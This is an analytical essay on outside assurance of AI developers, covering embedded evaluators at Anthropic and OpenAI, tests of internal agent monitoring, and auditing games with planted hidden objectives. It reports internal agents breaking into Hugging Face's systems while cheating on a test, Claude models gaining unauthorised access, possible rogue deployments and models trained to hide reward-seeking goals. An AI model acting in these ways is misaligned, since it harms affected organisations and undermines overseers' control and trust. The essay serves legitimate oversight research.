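Outsiders can't check METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up too. His argument is reasonable, but the redactions leave readers trusting METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's, with little more evidence than before.

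### Tests of internal monitoring

METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, such as how they used AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the assessment concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going if the company made a serious effort to shut it down.

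As part of this work, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI and found weaknesses in the software that monitors the company's agents. The researcher judged that these weaknesses would be very hard for current models to exploit, because monitors would probably detect the models' planning. METR was assessing danger, not comparing the companies' disclosures with their conduct, and its summary lists no changes that the companies made in response.

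OpenAI allowed a similar exercise from July 21 to August 11, 2026. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, each sent one researcher. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff, but OpenAI had someone accompany them on site, and they worked on company devices that never left the building.

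The outside reviewers found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched those that affected safeguards it was using, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report, but the public received only a broad summary, and the reviewers had no right to disclose on their own what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI was expanding the monitoring system during the review, so it might have fixed some of the weaknesses anyway, though probably not all of them, or not as soon.

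OpenAI's response to an earlier outside review is better documented. In 2025, outside assessors spent several weeks examining how the company estimated the worst that malicious users could do with gpt-oss, a model anyone can download and modify. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that the company changed its testing method as a result. OpenAI also published which recommendations it adopted and why it rejected the others. METR, one of the assessors, published its own summary of the recommendations and OpenAI's follow-up, so readers could compare the two accounts.

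### Investigations after incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI's internal agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood investigated. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI at first gave them two days on site, then invited them back twice, for six days in total. The three researchers therefore had at most 18 working days between them.

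The team delegated much of the analysis to AI agents because there was so much material, though it considered them less reliable than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three researchers, wrote that these agents' conclusions were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. The team was studying what OpenAI's agents had done and why, and did not set out to verify a particular safety disclosure. OpenAI later cited the investigation as part of the outside work it wanted to deepen.

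Anthropic found an error in its own search for incidents while preparing for a review, before the reviewers had begun. On July 30 the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, which it had found by searching about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in August, while gathering records for METR, staff discovered that the search had missed some records, which contained a fourth incident.

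Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, more than 3,000 times as many as before, and found no other case as serious. It corrected its public account and notified the organisations affected. Staff found the omission while doing work that METR's involvement required, which is some of the best evidence that an upcoming review can change what a developer does. However, they might have found it later anyway, and nobody outside Anthropic had confirmed the larger search's result when the company published it.

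Government tests have also prompted fixes, as Brundage and colleagues noted, but a case from August 2026 shows how hard it can be to attribute a fix to one test. On August 4, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes changes the company made by the end of that month. But Anthropic had disclosed three incidents of its own five days before the institute's report, and it presented the changes as a response to both. The company planned to have METR review the incidents independently.

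### What assessors may see and publish

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar pledge, and both companies have since announced terms. Anthropic's arrangement with METR is broader than OpenAI's with Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers.

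| | METR at Anthropic (October) | Apollo at OpenAI (November) |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| What the company can withhold | Customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture | Information it considers technically infeasible to share, a security risk or valuable intellectual property |
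| Conversations with staff | Employees may share information as they would with a colleague | OpenAI selects the employees |
| Redactions | Narrow categories agreed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion |
| What the assessor can say about redactions | Whether they were justified | How they affect the conclusions |

Anthropic's terms come from CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes most of Apollo's terms. Mother Jones adds OpenAI's grounds for withholding information and its right to choose whom Apollo speaks to.

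Apollo also faces a restriction on publishing what employees tell it. If an engineer mentions that a team skipped a safety test, for example, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can verify it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Readers would then know that information was missing, but not whether it was serious.

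OpenAI signed agreements with three other organisations at the same time. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI acknowledged that the assessment would be narrower than METR proposed. OpenAI has also provisionally agreed to another test of its monitoring, which could show whether the patches from the summer work. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, using only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but it will also publish findings. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

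Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of the assessor's team and choose which employees the team interviews. A company could use the power to approve assessors to keep out someone who works for a competitor, or someone who asks awkward questions.

OpenAI's stated policy in 2025 was to offer all its assessors payment or free use of its models, regardless of the result, though some decline the money. Anthropic is directly funding its evaluation by the consultancy Accenture, while non-profits would use their own funds, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture and Anthropic already have a joint business group, so Accenture could lose much more than an assessment fee if its findings damaged the partnership. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded assessors shouldn't have other significant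 business with the companies they assess.

Publication terms have become less restrictive. In 2025, OpenAI's contracts required assessors to get its written approval before publishing. Anthropic could veto METR's earlier reviews but never did, and the only cuts METR reported in the reviews up to May 2026 came from rewording one minor objection. Under the new arrangement, Anthropic has no veto over METR's findings. CNA reports that both companies had sought significant control over publication, and that Anthropic became more open during the negotiations. Anthropic still requires SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit with more limited access, to get approval before publishing.

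### Why companies agree, and why critics object

Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. It says it can't publish everything about its safety work because some details would help malicious users or competitors, so it lets an assessor see those details and report conclusions. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company withholds model architecture because the same assessors may work for its rivals. METR's embedded team can't share its work even with METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects.

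OpenAI argues that public reports from independent assessors will show people more clearly how companies manage risks, and that access to internal material may help assessors find failures OpenAI hadn't anticipated. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House accord. It was also under pressure over the Hugging Face incident, so its motives are hard to separate.

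In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) points out a weakness in the bank comparison. A bank can't dismiss its regulator, but Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job and too close to the people it assesses. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges doubts that METR would meet the legal standard of independence for financial auditors.

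These objections predate the October terms, which covered publication but not Anthropic's power to end the arrangement. METR's record partly answers the worry about closeness, because an assessor that wanted only to please Anthropic would be unlikely to call the company's evidence inadequate or report that the company had understated how fast it was progressing. The social ties could still have softened criticisms that METR never published.

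Critics of OpenAI mostly object to the access it offers assessors. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall well short of Altman's pledge, and reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, argues that a truly independent investigation wouldn't let the company decide so much of what its assessors examine. In October, METR had asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, allow prompt publication, and disclose any limits on access.

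Private interviews matter more if employees think they could lose their jobs for speaking up. Mowshowitz, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in the same week that David Robinson, who had led the writing of its safety reports, resigned in protest. Mowshowitz describes the company as "feeling forced" to dismiss them. The dismissals alone don't show retaliation, since a company can have legitimate reasons to dismiss a safety researcher. Critics may still see them as a warning to other staff, and colleagues who are unsure of the reason may be more guarded in an interview that their employer has arranged.

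ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI over its safety practices in November 2026, and that Attorney General Rob Bonta called the Hugging Face break-in just one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". Bonta also alleges that OpenAI's internal culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety and accountability. No court has ruled on these allegations yet. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over records that a voluntary assessor would have to request, so the case may eventually provide evidence about OpenAI's practices that the company's own agreements don't.

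### Budgets, staffing and launches

There is no public evidence that any of these reviews changed a developer's safety budget, the size of its safety team or a release date. The documented responses are specific fixes, including patched monitoring, a revised testing method and corrected reports. Some of these took staff time and computing power. Anthropic's search of 481 million records, for example, counts as safety spending, but it was a single project.

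Tom's Guide reports the closest thing to a budget commitment, an announcement that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Nobody can say how much of this is new without knowing what Anthropic would otherwise have spent. The pledge also came with the launch of an assessment partnership, before Accenture could have reported any findings, so it can't be a response to them.

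Companies have changed release plans for safety reasons, but apparently on their own judgement. ITPro reported that OpenAI decided not to release its next Astra model after finding that a new agent hadn't stayed within the scope of its tasks. Amodei, responding to critics, named a delay to Anthropic's Mythos model as one of the company's costly choices. Neither company publicly credited an outside reviewer. OpenAI says third-party assessments have shaped its launch decisions, but its examples are a better testing method and expert ratings it took into account, and neither involves a postponed launch.

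The incidents of summer 2026 make it harder to tell whether assessors changed what developers did. They gave OpenAI and Anthropic reason both to improve their safeguards and to invite assessors, so the two would probably have happened together even if the assessors had no influence. A researcher could learn more by tracking individual recommendations. In March, METR advised Anthropic to expand its monitoring of Claude Code, the AI coding tool its staff use, from 10% of activity to nearly all of it. If Anthropic published the share it monitored each quarter and an embedded assessor confirmed the figure, outsiders could see whether and how quickly the company followed the advice.

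## How often assurance catches reports that diverge from practice

METR found inaccurate statements in Anthropic's risk reports, but nobody knows how many it missed. Calculating a detection rate requires knowing how many disclosures diverged from practice, including those the assessor missed. An honest assessor can't supply that number, because they would have reported any divergence they knew about.

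### What is a clean report worth?

Even a rough detection rate would help readers decide how far to trust a clean report. Suppose assessors examine 1,000 disclosures, 200 of which diverge from practice, and they catch half of the divergent ones and wrongly flag 5% of the sound ones. Then 100 divergent and 760 sound disclosures get clean reports, so about 12% of the disclosures that pass are divergent. If the assessors catch 80% of the divergent ones instead, only 40 pass and the figure falls to 5%.

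In general, if a share *b* of disclosures diverge, assurance catches a share *d* of those, and it wrongly flags a share *e* of sound ones, the divergent share of the disclosures that pass is

*b*(1 − *d*) / [*b*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *b*)(1 − *e*)].

The answer depends heavily on *b*, which nobody has measured for AI developers. The table keeps *e* at 5%.

| Share of all disclosures that diverge | Divergent share of those that pass, if assurance catches 50% | The same, if it catches 80% | Share of flagged disclosures that really diverge, if it catches 50% |
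|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | 1% | 34% |
| 20% | 12% | 5% | 71% |
| 50% | 34% | 17% | 91% |

If divergence is rare enough, most flagged developers will have reported their practices accurately, and buyers who drop them will be punishing honest companies. A pass is evidence that a disclosure is accurate only if assessors flag divergent disclosures more often than accurate ones. If 20% of disclosures diverged from practice and assessors flagged 5% of both kinds, 20% of those that passed would still diverge.

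An assessor who checks only a sample of claims can judge each one correctly and still have a low detection rate. Suppose a system card contains 200 claims, two of them false, and the assessor checks 20 at random. The chance of picking at least one false claim is 19%. With ten false claims, it is 66%. Random sampling is therefore more likely to catch widespread carelessness than one or two deliberate false claims.

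### Finding out what assessors missed

Researchers can plant faults for assessors to find, have someone repeat the assessor's work, or wait for later evidence to show whether the report was accurate. Each method can make the estimated detection rate too high or too low.

| Method | Source of the true answer | Why the rate may look too high | Why the rate may look too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults | The researcher created the fault | Assessors know there is something to find | The researcher may hide a fault better than a careless company would |
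| Back-checks | A second assessor repeats the work | Faults that both assessors miss go uncounted | Conditions may change between checks, or the second assessor may be wrong |
| Later exposure | A lawsuit, leak or accident | Faults that never come out go uncounted | Faults that the assessor caught and the company fixed rarely make the news |

The best estimates so far come from the back-checks on pollution auditors in Gujarat.

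Two independent checks can also give an estimate of how many divergences both missed, using a method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose one assessor finds 12 divergences in a set of disclosures, another finds ten, and six are on both lists. The second assessor found half of the first one's 12. If the second assessor also found half of all the divergences, there are about 20 in total. The two lists contain 16 between them, so about four are on neither list, and the first assessor found about 60% of the total.

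This works only if the second assessor is equally likely to find problems the first one found and problems the first one missed. If a company hides the same problems from both, the method will underestimate the total and so overestimate the detection rate.

### Models with planted faults

AI researchers have practised investigating models by planting flaws in them. Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* describes a 2025 game in which one group secretly trained a model with a flaw and four other teams tried to find it. The flaw involved reward models, AI systems that imitate human judgement to score a chatbot's answers during training.

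The first group taught a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku about 52 invented errors in reward models, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They trained it to exploit 47 of the errors, and it also exploited others it hadn't practised on. It had learned a general objective of getting high scores, even for bad answers. They also trained it not to admit to this objective.

After an initial investigation, each team received one of the 52 behaviours as a clue and had to explain its cause and list the others. The three teams that succeeded could all search a sample of the model's training data, while the team that failed could not. In the best-performing team, one researcher found the crucial documents in 90 minutes.

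Those documents made the game easier than a real investigation might be, because they explicitly discussed the invented errors and a simple search of the data for text about badly behaved AI found them. A flaw that arises by accident may leave no such documents. Three successes in four attempts is compatible with a true success rate from 19% to 99%, and all four teams examined the same flaw. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from how the teams compared.

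In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI investigator, which let them repeat the game thousands of times. They trained 56 models, one for each combination of 14 hidden behaviours, two ways of planting the behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess. The behaviours included flattering users and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model, then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right.

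With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tool, which had another AI write varied texts for the model to continue, raised this to 58%. The success rate also depended on how the researchers had trained the models. Averaged across tools, it ranged from 51.3% for the easiest group to 22.2% for the hardest, where no tool added more than about two percentage points. Nobody knows which group best resembles models with accidental flaws.

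A real assessor couldn't submit ten conclusions and get credit for the best one. But Haiku 4.5 is one of Anthropic's smaller models, so a stronger investigator would probably find more. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't show how often the investigator would wrongly flag a sound model. That leaves *e* in the clean-report formula unknown.

Both games test whether an investigator can find a fault in a model, not whether an assessor can catch a company's false statement. These are different tasks, because a system card may be honest about a model with an undiscovered flaw, or may falsely claim that the safety team reviewed a model that happens to be harmless.

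Developers could measure how often assessors catch false statements by planting errors in a draft system card. With the assessor's agreement, staff might alter ten claims in a card containing 100, then hand over the draft with the genuine records. The share of altered claims the assessor caught would be its detection rate, and the share of accurate claims it disputed would be its false-alarm rate. This seems practical, since Anthropic already shows METR drafts. But the detection rate would overstate how well the assessor could do against a company that also falsified its records.

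### A trial of assurance in two organisations

The prototype in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, January 2026) comes closer to checking a company's practices. An assessor interviews the people involved in an AI system, from executives to users, and collects data, code and documents. The assessor grades each stage of the work on a four-step scale and gives the whole system one of four verdicts. One verdict is that the assessor had too little access to judge, so a lack of evidence can't lead to a pass.

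They tried the prototype on a large firm's tool for tagging documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, interviewing 11 people in total. One of the document tool's designers said that "no one was asking for" it. Executives had wanted to show that the firm was doing something with AI, and the firm never deployed the tool. Six experts in AI assurance, auditing or governance also gave their opinions of the prototype after a ten-minute presentation.

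These tests assessed whether the method was workable and could reveal problems. They can't give a detection rate because nobody knew how many problems existed. The researchers also didn't collect the data, performance results or documentation, so they had little to check people's statements against. They used the first pilot to design parts of the method, and they describe their evidence as exploratory.

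The interviews revealed an obstacle to detection. Staff had left both projects, and one remaining participant struggled to answer questions about work done long before. An assessor who arrives a year after a launch may have similar trouble finding out who approved it and why. Kim and colleagues recommend starting assurance early. One of the experts couldn't imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to third-party assurance, and another thought the method less suitable for general-purpose AI. PwC, an accounting firm that sells assurance services, sponsors a research centre that helped fund the work.

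### Seals that websites paid for

There is a longer record of problems being found at websites after they were certified. TRUSTe sold privacy seals to websites for up to $7,999 a year and relied mainly on the sites' own assessments of their practices. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared certified sites with about half a million other popular sites. It used data from SiteAdvisor, whose software gave each site a new email address, counted the junk mail that followed, and scanned the site's downloads for spyware.

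| Seal | Certified sites | Untrustworthy, with the seal | Untrustworthy, without the seal |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | 924 | 5.4% | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine | 287 | 1.0% | 2.5% |

Sites with a TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. BBBOnLine evaluated applicants in more detail and did better, but only three of its sites failed the tests, so its advantage could be due to chance.

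Edelman's explanation is that dubious sites are especially keen to look trustworthy, and an easy certificate lets them do so. Certified sites can then be worse on average than uncertified ones, even if the certifier catches many bad applicants. Suppose 100 of 1,000 sites are bad, and half of the bad sites apply for a seal but only 10% of the good ones do. If the certifier rejects half of the bad applicants and none of the good ones, 25 bad sites and 90 good ones get a seal. Bad sites then make up 22% of certified sites but only 8% of the rest. Comparing assured AI developers with unassured ones could mislead in the same way if developers with something to hide were the keenest to get an easy certificate.

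TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings of an early version of the study. It replied that 12% of applicants failed to earn a seal and that every certified site had to make changes before certification. Those changes may have been worthwhile, but neither figure shows how many untrustworthy applicants earned a seal. A fairer objection is that SiteAdvisor tested for practices that TRUSTe's rules allowed, such as sending hundreds of emails a week, so some of the sites the study counted as untrustworthy may have kept all their promises. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

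TRUSTe more clearly missed a divergence at Gratis Internet. It investigated the company in 2004 after users complained, and cleared it. According to Edelman, a lawsuit by New York's attorney general later revealed that Gratis had sold the personal details of 7.2 million users, although its privacy policy promised not to.

The FTC (2015), the US consumer protection agency, also alleged that TRUSTe skipped more than 1,000 promised annual reviews between 2006 and 2013. PNRC's *FTC Penalizes TRUSTe* (2014) reports that TRUSTe settled without admitting wrongdoing and said it had missed less than 10% of the reviews due. If an assessor's reviews catch half of all divergences, skipping a tenth of the reviews lowers the overall detection rate only to 45%, whereas weak reviews could lower it much further.

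ControlScan, which sold security and privacy seals to websites, was a worse case. The FTC (2010) alleged that it had issued seals with "little or no verification" of the sites' protections. The seals displayed the current date, but ControlScan reviewed no site daily and some less than weekly, according to the law firm Olshan. ControlScan settled, and the FTC (2010) order bars it from misrepresenting what anyone has verified or how often. The FTC's case was about how ControlScan described its checks, so it doesn't show how many of the sites were insecure. It suggests that an AI assurance report should state what the assessor tested and when.

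Certificates based on factory visits can fail too. In 2012, auditors certified that a factory in Pakistan met a respected standard for working conditions. Weeks later, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some trapped by locked emergency exits and barred windows. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) describes these as clear violations of the standard. The auditors may have overlooked them, or managers may have unlocked the exits for the visit. When violations come to light later, it is often unclear whether the assessor was careless or the company behaved well only while the assessor was there.

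### Which auditors report more problems?

Short and colleagues studied nearly 17,000 audits of factories that supply multinational companies. One large auditing firm carried out all the audits and found an average of 6.5 violations of the buyer's code of conduct per audit.

| Feature of the audit | Difference in violations recorded |
|---|---|
| An auditor on the team had audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
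| The supplier or its agent paid, instead of the buyer | 8% fewer |
| The team's best-trained auditor had taken seven more training courses | About one more violation |
| The team included men and women, instead of only men | 7% more |
| The visit was unannounced | 0.2 more violations, which could be chance |

The researchers compared audits of the same factory, so differences between factories don't explain these results. The auditing firm assigned auditors mainly by language and availability, which makes the findings on rotation and training fairly credible. The finding on payment is weaker, because suppliers may pay for different kinds of audit than buyers do.

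More recorded violations don't necessarily mean more accurate reports either, since a strict auditor may also record trivial or mistaken ones. If all the recorded violations were real and the true number stayed the same, an 8% fall in recorded violations would lower a detection rate of 50% to 46%. That change is much smaller than the rise from about 35% to 85% in Gujarat, where changing who paid was only one of several reforms. Changing only who pays an AI assessor may therefore have little effect.

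Rotating assessors may also do more harm than good if a new assessor misses more while learning a developer's systems than a familiar one would overlook. Training assessors looks safer. In a separate analysis of factory audits, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) found that suppliers' working conditions also improved more when auditors were highly trained. This is a correlation, but it concerns the conditions themselves and not only the number of violations auditors recorded.

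Second checks have the strongest support because the Gujarat trial was randomised, although it couldn't separate their effect from the effects of the other reforms. They also give assessors a reason to be accurate and produce the data needed to estimate a detection rate.

The evidence on access is thin for such an important question. In Anthropic's game, only the team without training data failed, but there was only one such team. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another game in which investigators who could only prompt the models could not identify those that deliberately underperformed on tests. In their own experiments, however, tools for inspecting a model's internal workings did worse than the best tools for questioning it, and one of them cut the success rate to 22.3% by sending the investigator after false leads, so extra access helps only if the assessor knows how to use it. None of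 these games included staff interviews or launch records, which an assessor would need to catch a false claim about a company's practices.
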